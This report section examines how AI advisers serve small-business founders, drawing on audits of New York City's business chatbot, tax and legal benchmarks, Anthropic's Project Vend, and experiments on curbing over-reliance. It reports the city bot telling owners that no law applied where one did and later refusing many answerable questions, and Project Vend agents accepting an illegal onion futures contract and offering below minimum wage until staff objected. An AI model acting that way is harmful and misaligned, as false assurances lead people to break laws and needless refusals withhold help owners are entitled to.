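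## Compliance and fundraising: documented errors and audits

If a planning tool has the café's website, which lists sandwiches, and the owner's plan to open a second shop, it has enough information to prompt her to say where she will make them, and her answer will identify the labelling duty.

Compliance is the clearest test of whether an AI adviser raises unknown unknowns. A legal duty exists whether or not the founder has heard of it, and a lawyer can list the duties that apply to a given firm. A scorer can then calculate the share of those duties that the adviser raised, without waiting three years to see how the firm does. Legal questions also make up about a tenth of business owners' chatbot use in OpenAI's sample.

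Most audits start with a question about a particular rule, so they don't test whether the adviser would raise a rule the founder didn't know to ask about. A proper test would start with an ordinary request, such as "Help me plan my second shop", and count how many duties on a lawyer's list the adviser mentions.

### New York City's chatbot for business owners

In autumn 2023, New York City put a chatbot on its website to help business owners follow the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. Reporters from The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, tested it in March 2024. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of their investigation, describes what they asked.

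New York City's AI chatbot said that a restaurant could refuse cash and that no city regulation required businesses to accept it, even though the city had passed a law in 2020 requiring them to. It also said that employers could take workers' tips, that funeral homes could conceal their prices, and that no rules covered telling staff about schedule changes. When ten Markup employees separately asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, all ten got the same wrong answer, although the bot had once given a reporter the right one. Days later, it suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*).

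The false "no regulations" answers are the most worrying for a founder. An owner who asks whether she can refuse cash has a known unknown, because she suspects there may be a rule. The bot's answer replaces her suspicion with what Smithson calls false conviction, and she has less reason to check than before she asked.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer.

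By late 2025 the city put the bot's accuracy above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) disputed this figure because city staff had divided by a count of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked gave an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025, and even that range relied on the city's own marking. The bot had also started refusing questions it should have answered, including 23 of 48 in one city analysis. A refusal does less harm than a false answer because the business owner still knows she needs to find the answer.

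Users' ratings were no better as a measure of accuracy. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The city divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%, while the auditors divided them by all ratings and got 71%. Neither figure is an error rate, since an owner who believes a false answer has no reason to rate it negatively.

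The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that the bot was gone, though city agencies continue to use other AI tools.

A current model would probably answer the cash question correctly. But the bot made its errors even though it was meant to rely on official pages, so a chatbot that uses official sources can still give answers that don't match them.

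### Tax tests from 2024 to 2026

Tests of AI on tax have become harder. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), a watchdog within the US tax agency, describes an early 2024 test in which the Washington Post put 16 complex questions to the chatbots of two leading American tax-preparation companies. Later testers asked AI to prepare whole tax returns. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) had models calculate personal returns. The New York Times gave Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok the details of eight fictional taxpayers, and The Star reprinted its article as *A word to the wise* (2026).

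Two newer tests let models work as agents, with tools and official documents. In Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, models fill in a blank return for each of 55 fictional taxpayers. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* contains 193 research questions about American corporate tax, mostly the kind a large company's tax department handles.

| Test | Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, in Taxpayer Advocate Service | Early 2024 | Two tax companies' chatbots | Up to 50% of first answers inaccurate or irrelevant |
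| *TaxCalcBench* | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% of returns entirely right |
| New York Times, in The Star | March 2026 | Four chatbots | Refund or tax bill wrong by over $2,000 on average |
| Vals AI | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, best of 18 | 49% of answers met every requirement |
| Vals AI | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 21% of answers met every requirement |
| Columbia DAPLab | 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, best of nine | 64% of returns right in every key field |

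Models have very probably improved, but the tests differ too much for the table to show by how much. *TaxCalcBench* and *TaxLab* are the most similar, since both cover American personal returns and require every graded item to be correct. But the agents in *TaxLab* could consult official guidance, which raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points.

Strict scoring also treats small mistakes the same as large ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of individual lines right in *TaxCalcBench*, but one early error can make later lines of a return wrong too. Some errors were only a few dollars, because models calculated tax from the bracket percentages where the official method uses a lookup table. When a few dollars' difference was allowed, Gemini's share of correct returns rose from 32% to 52%. Other errors involved entire tax credits, which can be worth thousands of dollars.

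The New York Times found that the chatbots did better when testers sorted every figure by the official form it belonged to and uploaded the forms. Few small-business owners could do that, since it requires knowing which forms and claims apply. Ordinary tax software instead asks people about their lives and works out the forms from their answers. Those questions may be more useful than the calculations to an owner who doesn't know that a tax relief exists.

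### Wrong answers and missing ones

Suppose ten duties apply to a firm, and an adviser mentions six and explains five of those correctly. Its explanations are 83% accurate, but it has correctly explained only half the duties that apply. Auditors who ask about one named rule at a time could report the 83% and miss the four duties the adviser didn't mention.

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers first mark whether an AI model's answer addresses an issue, then separately mark whether it reaches the right conclusion on that issue. The same scheme would suit a founder's compliance questions.

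The tax tests mostly count errors and omissions together. In *Tax Agent Bench*, experts wrote an average of about 24 checks per question, and a model fails a check if it gets the required point wrong or leaves it out. Vals AI has some evidence that omissions are common. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 wrote the shortest answers and had the lowest shares of fully correct ones, as one would expect if they left things out.

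One published question asks how New York and California allocate a tax credit that a firm passes to one of its partners, and whether they refund the part that exceeds the partner's own tax. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero. Eleven of those failed the same essential check, on how New York treats a partner who gets credits from more than one firm. The question doesn't mention such a partner. A founder with a stake in two businesses would need that information and may well not know to ask for it.

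Longer answers give a founder more of the important points, but the founder has to find them among everything else, as with the café owner's 20 warnings. Answers from the three most accurate models averaged between 2,366 and 2,757 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 601 words and passed every check.

*TaxLab* comes closer to testing the café owner's situation. It withholds some facts from the model, and a simulated taxpayer reveals them only in reply to a specific question. A model that doesn't ask must guess the fact or leave it out. However, the main scores don't distinguish a failure to ask from a failure to calculate. The boxes on an empty tax return also suggest what to ask, while a request for a fundraising plan includes no such checklist.

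A small test by the personal finance site NerdWallet found some of the clearest omissions. Three testers put seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, producing 63 conversations. Woock reports in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* that the chatbots correctly answered nearly all the questions from a practice exam for tax professionals. But when a tester said they had never filed a return, one chatbot left out the filing deadline and the penalties for not filing. It would almost certainly have given the right date if asked. Woock gives examples of omissions but does not report how often they occurred.

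Legal tests have similar limits. *PLawBench* (2026) includes an analysis of 183 low-scoring answers from simulated legal consultations. Models often failed to follow up on evidence or confirm key facts, but low-scoring answers alone can't show how common these faults are. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model covered 58% of the questions a competent lawyer would ask, which is the closest figure to an omission rate. Their cases were court disputes, and neither their study nor the tax tests measured how many of an ordinary small firm's duties an adviser fails to mention.

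### Raising money

Some ways of raising money plainly don't suit some firms, even though fundraising has no official list of right answers. When Otis and colleagues built the Kenyan adviser, they expected that GPT-4 might recommend venture capital if asked how to raise capital. Venture capitalists buy shares that they hope to sell for many times the price, so they are a poor match for a food stall earning a few hundred dollars a month at best. The researchers' standing instructions steered the model towards family and friends, or a *chama*, an informal savings group.

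Otis and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 made the unsuitable suggestion without those instructions. A likely reason for the suggestion is that much of what people write about raising money concerns technology startups. The instructions made the advice more suitable for the group, but not necessarily more informative, since a Kenyan owner probably already knows about family loans and *chamas*. They could also have kept GPT-4 from suggesting venture capital to the rare owner whose firm could use it. The café owner's ordinary chatbot has no such instructions unless she writes them, and she would need to know which kinds of funding to rule out.

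There is little evidence on written pitches. In the 2024 accelerator experiment, investors slightly preferred GPT-3.5's business plans, but they gave only ratings. Their ratings can't show whether an AI-written plan contains invented figures, or whether a hundred founders using the same model would send investors similar plans. The "trendslop" tests make such similarity plausible, because models kept choosing the same strategies for different companies, but in those tests the models chose between two options rather than writing pitches.

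Invented figures would be the more serious fault for a founder. If a chatbot makes up the size of the local lunch market and she leaves the number in her application, she is presenting it to the bank as her own claim.

Raising money can also create new legal duties. The café plan relies on crowdfunding for part of the £80,000. If backers receive shares instead of free coffee, securities laws will apply in many countries. An owner who asks a chatbot only for a campaign page may not learn this, even if the page is well written.

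### When the AI runs the shop

A founder can reject a chatbot's bad idea. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Kenyan trial's researchers contrast this with Project Vend, in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, which told Claude that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit.

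The first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. The Decoder reports that the model turned down $100 for a product worth $15. The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools, and largely eliminated weeks with losses. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most useful changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer.

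The legal mistakes in the second phase are the most relevant to founders. An Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shopkeeper agent and a second agent acting as chief executive both responded positively. The chief executive agent suggested a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts, and the chief executive agent cancelled the deal.

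Claude could probably have described the Act if asked, but neither agent raised the question of whether any law applied, and a person had to bring it up. The second agent did not help, and Anthropic notes that it shared many of the first one's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A founder who asks one chatbot to check another's plan may have the same problem.

In another incident, the shopkeeper tried to recruit an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague again objected. So even this shop had people checking its decisions, and the agents could not buy anything without a human. Employees were also trying to trick the model, so the number of mistakes is a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary shop.

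Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of whole stores and cafés, with people doing the physical work. One agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of running a San Francisco shop at a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that in its first two weeks, Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders.

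The café owner has more control than anyone buying from Luna, since nothing happens until she acts. But she may be the only person who reads her plan, while Anthropic had many employees, one of whom happened to know about onions.

### From known cases to a rate

These cases show that certain errors happen, and often how they happen, but not how many founders they affect. The Markup's reporters could not tell whether any business had acted on the New York bot's answers.

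In December 2025, Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, commissioned a widely cited poll of 500 accountants and bookkeepers in the United Kingdom. *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2025) reports that half knew of businesses that had lost money through incorrect or misleading AI advice. The losses included fines, overpayments and missed allowances. Nearly a third of respondents saw client mistakes caused by AI advice every week, most often over business expenses or VAT, the British sales tax. Dext repeated the survey in Australia in May 2026, and 63% knew of a business that had lost money, according to *Australian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026).

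Dext has an interest in the result, and its press release recommends specialist tools over general chatbots. The respondents also have an interest, since 72% of the British group had seen more clients use AI to challenge professional advice. The kinds of mistake they describe are still plausible, given how models performed on the tax tests.

The main problem is what the 50% counts. It is the share of accountants who know of at least one case, not the share of businesses harmed. Accountancy Age's *AI ‘slop’ in the books* (2026) turned it into half of *firms* having seen clients lose money, which is a stronger claim. If an accountant has n clients and each has a chance p of such a loss, the chance that the accountant has at least one case is

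1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 50 clients each, half of all accountants would have at least one client who had lost money if only 1.4% of clients had. With 200 clients each, 0.35% would be enough. The true rate could be higher, because accountants don't hear about every loss, or lower, because several accountants may have heard about the same business. A second vendor's survey has the same weakness. News in the Channel's *Ravical* reports that more than half of the accountancy firms surveyed had corrected inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, but each firm counts once whether it did so for one client or a hundred.

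Any survey of accountants would also miss some losses. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes a consultant, Zhiyao Pei, who asked three chatbots how a California business tax would apply, got conflicting answers and paid the highest amount. If a lower answer was right, Pei overpaid, but nobody will record the loss unless someone redoes the calculation. Omissions are even harder to trace, because an owner who misses a tax allowance that her chatbot never mentioned has no wrong answer to show her accountant.

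## Tests of ways to reduce over-reliance and raise unasked questions

A founder may never notice what her chatbot left out, so a remedy has to work before she decides. Researchers have tried changing the adviser and changing the steps people follow when using it. A founder can also give the adviser more information, such as her contracts. This looks like the best way to raise facts specific to her situation, but it has the least evidence behind it.

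### A strategy adviser built from several parts

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, built Aristotle, an AI system that coaches managers through a strategic decision. The full version has ten LLM assistants, each with its own task, and a program that passes the user's messages to the right one. Two assistants help the user state the problem, four help develop a theory of how the business would create value, and four help evaluate that theory, for instance by attaching probabilities to its parts.

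For their experiment, the researchers cut this to three assistants: one that sorted messages, one that proposed theories and one that explained and coached. In December 2024, 976 managers from an online panel each wrote at least 250 words on how a technology startup could profitably halve restaurant food waste within five years. They then revised their text alone, with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, or with the three-part system, also running on GPT-4o. Two experts scored every version from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI.

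The table shows changes relative to managers who revised alone. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Three-part system |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' quality score, all managers | +0.26* | −0.03 |
| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points* |
| Managers' confidence in their theory (1–7) | +0.21* | +0.23* |
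| Quality score, managers with 10 or more years' experience | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| Confidence, same managers | +0.23 | +0.39* |
| Quality score, managers with PhDs | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| Own estimate of success, same managers | +4.7 points* | +8.4 points* |

On average, the ordinary chatbot improved the managers' work, while the specialised system only made them more optimistic. Experienced managers' work did improve with the specialised system. Their confidence also rose by 0.39, more than the average manager's, although the abstract describes the gain as "without confidence inflation". Only 184 managers were experienced, and chance could easily explain the difference between their results with the two systems.

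Managers with different backgrounds used the three-part system differently. Those with PhDs often asked it to do the whole task, and 64% of them sent it only one message, compared with 34% with the ordinary chatbot. Experienced managers more often asked it to evaluate or refine their own ideas. Csaszar and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that an adviser's design determines whether people evaluate critically or delegate passively, but this variation among users of the same design supports a weaker claim.

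The experiment also provides little evidence about unknown unknowns, because the shortened system left out the assistants that help people state the problem and test their assumptions. Those assistants were the most likely to ask the café owner whether she should open a second café at all.

### Advisers that ask first

Models seldom ask for missing facts unprompted, so some designers build questions into the product, as in BizChat, a tool for small businesses. Pang and colleagues built Hippo, which displays a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. Their early prototype stopped at every step for confirmation, which demanded too much attention. The later version pauses only when it needs clarification or more context about the user, who can skip the question.

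In a study with 16 people, users reported feeling more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions than with a simpler editable display. They also felt more confident in their final decisions, but that is a benefit only if the decisions were better too, which users' ratings can't show.

Hippo's questions come from gaps in the model's own reasoning, so nothing prompts a question about guarantees if that reasoning never mentions them.

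### Co-STORM and the search results nobody used

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Co-STORM, a research tool for people who don't know what to ask. The user names a topic and a goal, then watches several AI agents discuss the topic and can interrupt at any time. Three agents play experts in different fields, who search the web and take turns asking and answering questions. When two expert turns in a row only give answers, a moderator agent asks a question that moves the discussion in a new direction.

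The moderator finds its question among search results that the experts retrieved but didn't use. It ranks each one by

score = √(T × (1 − Q)),

where T is the result's similarity in meaning to the whole topic and Q its similarity to the question behind the search. Suppose an expert has searched for the cost of fitting out a café. A price list with T = 0.7 and Q = 0.9 scores 0.26. A page about landlords ending leases early, with T = 0.6 and Q = 0.2, scores 0.69, so the moderator would ask about leases. The formula favours information that is relevant to the topic but that nobody asked for.

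In automated tests on 100 topics from real users, an AI grader gave Co-STORM's reports 3.05 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for a chatbot with web search. Removing the moderator worsened the results more than cutting the experts to one.

Twenty volunteers then compared Co-STORM with either Google Search or the chatbot. They rated Co-STORM higher for serendipity, meaning useful discoveries they had not been looking for. It scored 3.9 against 2.7 for Google, and 3.8 against 2.8 for the chatbot. Most also preferred it overall. But four of the 19 people with usable records said the chatbot was better at following instructions with a clear target, and Co-STORM is slower.

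These volunteers were exploring a topic, and nobody checked whether what they discovered would have changed a decision. Co-STORM also searches public web pages, so it could ask whether a lease can end early but could not read the café owner's lease. A general question might still be enough to make her check her own lease.

### AI devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever choice a group favours. People in this role often struggle to argue points they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The paper describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues gave the role to an LLM while groups made risk predictions. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions.

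In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether or not the underlying AI was accurate. An AI that recommended an answer had the opposite effect. An AI "analyzer", which supported the decision without recommending an answer, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the underlying AI performed badly.

If an adviser objects to everything, its objections don't help the café owner tell a good loan from a bad one. She would do better to judge each objection by whether she can check it.

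In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the AI's objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. A founder working by herself has no group to disagree with, so she would not get this benefit. Another junior member doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

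Cognitive forcing functions are steps meant to keep people from accepting advice too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

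When the advice was wrong, the forcing steps cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. They raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but the share was 49% among people who answered the same questions without AI. The experiment found no evidence that choosing first worked better than waiting or clicking.

Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice but by only 1 point overall, which implies that it fell by about 5 points on the rest. This is a rough inference from adjusted averages, and chance could explain a fall this small, but it fits the pattern of people rejecting more good advice. For founders, such steps are therefore best saved for decisions where following bad advice would do much more harm than missing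 good advice, such as signing for a loan.

People also liked and trusted the system less when they did better at resisting its mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert who expects consumers to abandon tools that demand mental effort, even when the effort would help them. A founder can impose the steps on herself, but she can also skip them when she is busy.

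Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing steps have worsened automation bias in some studies, and that doctors can develop "alert fatigue".

An experiment with GPT-4o suggests that time matters. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision about a town's chemical pollution, using documents that included a map of contaminated land and a leaked estimate of clean-up costs. People had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use the chatbot during different parts of that time. The scores mainly reflect how many valid arguments they made.

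| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With only 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst. With 30 minutes, starting alone looked better, although no two groups' scores differed significantly. The clearer benefit of late access with 30 minutes was that people's essays were significantly less one-sided than those of people who never had the chatbot, while making about as many arguments. That may be the best reason for a founder who is already attached to a plan to think alone before asking an AI adviser.

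### Listing assumptions and imagining failure

In a premortem, a planner assumes that the plan has already failed and lists the reasons. The café owner might write, "It is three years from now, both cafés have closed and I have lost my house. What happened?" She then has to explain a failure, which may be easier than finding fault with a plan she likes. Doing this might remind her of the paper she signed for the oven.

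In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises related to the premortem, though none of the experiments described here tested a premortem itself. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

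People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but not from the control group, which did neither exercise. When the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the order reversed, and people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving correct feedback.

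The abstract recommends the assumptions exercise, but the question is still open because two analyses support opposite conclusions. Participants found the "what if" exercise more helpful, even though it had the worst raw results, so a founder's sense that an exercise helped is weak evidence that it did.

### Asking several models

Asking the same model repeatedly, or asking several models, can average out erratic answers. Camuffo and colleagues cite work by Doshi and colleagues (2025) in which individual AI evaluations of strategic options were erratic and biased but became reliable when combined. In the Kickstarter contest, however, combining models' forecasts hardly improved on the best model.

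The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 40% chance of asking the café owner about guarantees. If their omissions are independent, the chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they either all ask or all fail to ask, the chance stays at 40%.

Real models probably fall somewhere between the two. Most models in Vals AI's tax test failed the same essential check on one question, and those in the "trendslop" study leaned towards the same strategies. Agreement among chatbots should therefore reassure the owner much less than agreement among independent advisers. Disagreement is more useful because it shows her which question to take to somebody else. Each extra model also adds false warnings for her to check.

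### Contracts, customers and professionals

Asking more models won't reveal what is in a lease that none of them has seen, so the café owner could upload it. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot had the text of every document, and the researchers found no case in their trials where it misreported one. That is encouraging, but a short set of documents is easier for a chatbot to handle than a folder of old contracts. The result also doesn't show that a model would notice a dangerous clause when the user has asked only for a fundraising plan.

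She should ask the chatbot for the page and exact wording of anything that could end her lease or make her personally liable. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Looking up one clause is much quicker than reading the whole lease. Before uploading contracts, she needs to check that their confidentiality terms allow it and find out what the chatbot company does with the files.

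A solicitor can interpret the guarantee, an accountant can check the sales-tax threshold, and customers at a trial stall can reveal facts that no document contains. How often such checks catch what a chatbot has left out is unknown. Their cost is easier to judge. A check is worth paying for if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that it prevents a loss, L is the size of the loss and c is the fee. If a solicitor charges £300 to read the guarantee and could save the owner £30,000, the check pays for itself on average when p is above 1%.

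### One procedure for the café

The café owner could combine these remedies before she signs for the £80,000. The last column shows how far researchers have tested each step.

| Step | What it might reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down her reasons and doubts before opening the chatbot | She might do better to improve the first café | Tested on others, with mixed results |
| 2. Have the chatbot interview her before it advises, with direct questions about leases, debts and permits | She signed something for the oven | Tested on others in a small study; tried with founders, but without a comparison group |
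| 3. Upload the lease, loan papers and accounts, and ask for dangerous clauses with page numbers | The landlord can end the lease in fourteen months | Untested |
| 4. Ask for the plan and its assumptions, and check each one | The repayments depend on the first café keeping its premises | Tested on others, with contradictory results |
| 5. Do a premortem alone, then ask the chatbot to add causes | An inspector could stop the sandwich sales over labelling | Untested |
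| 6. Give the same papers, but not the plan, to another company's model | The second shop takes her over the sales-tax threshold | Tested on forecasts, but untested for missing facts |
| 7. Talk to owners who trade on the new street | Roadworks will last eight months | Tested on founders only in a related form: cases from other firms revealed uses for AI, not hazards |
| 8. See a solicitor and an accountant, and run a lunch stall for a month | The old guarantee covers the new loan; few people there buy lunch | Untested as a check on AI advice |

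Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The first six steps might take two evenings, which is a lot for a decision about a flyer but not for one about a loan that could lead to her losing a house. If she has less time, she could start with steps 3 and 8, because they bring in facts from outside her memory and the chatbot's training.

The order matters too, because if she did the premortem after reading a polished plan, she might list only the risks the plan mentions. For the same reason, the second model should not see the first one's plan.

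The procedure can still miss the guarantee if she wrongly believes it has lapsed and her copy isn't in the folder, since the solicitor can read only what she brings. She can prevent this by asking the bank, before she signs, for a copy of every guarantee it holds in her name.
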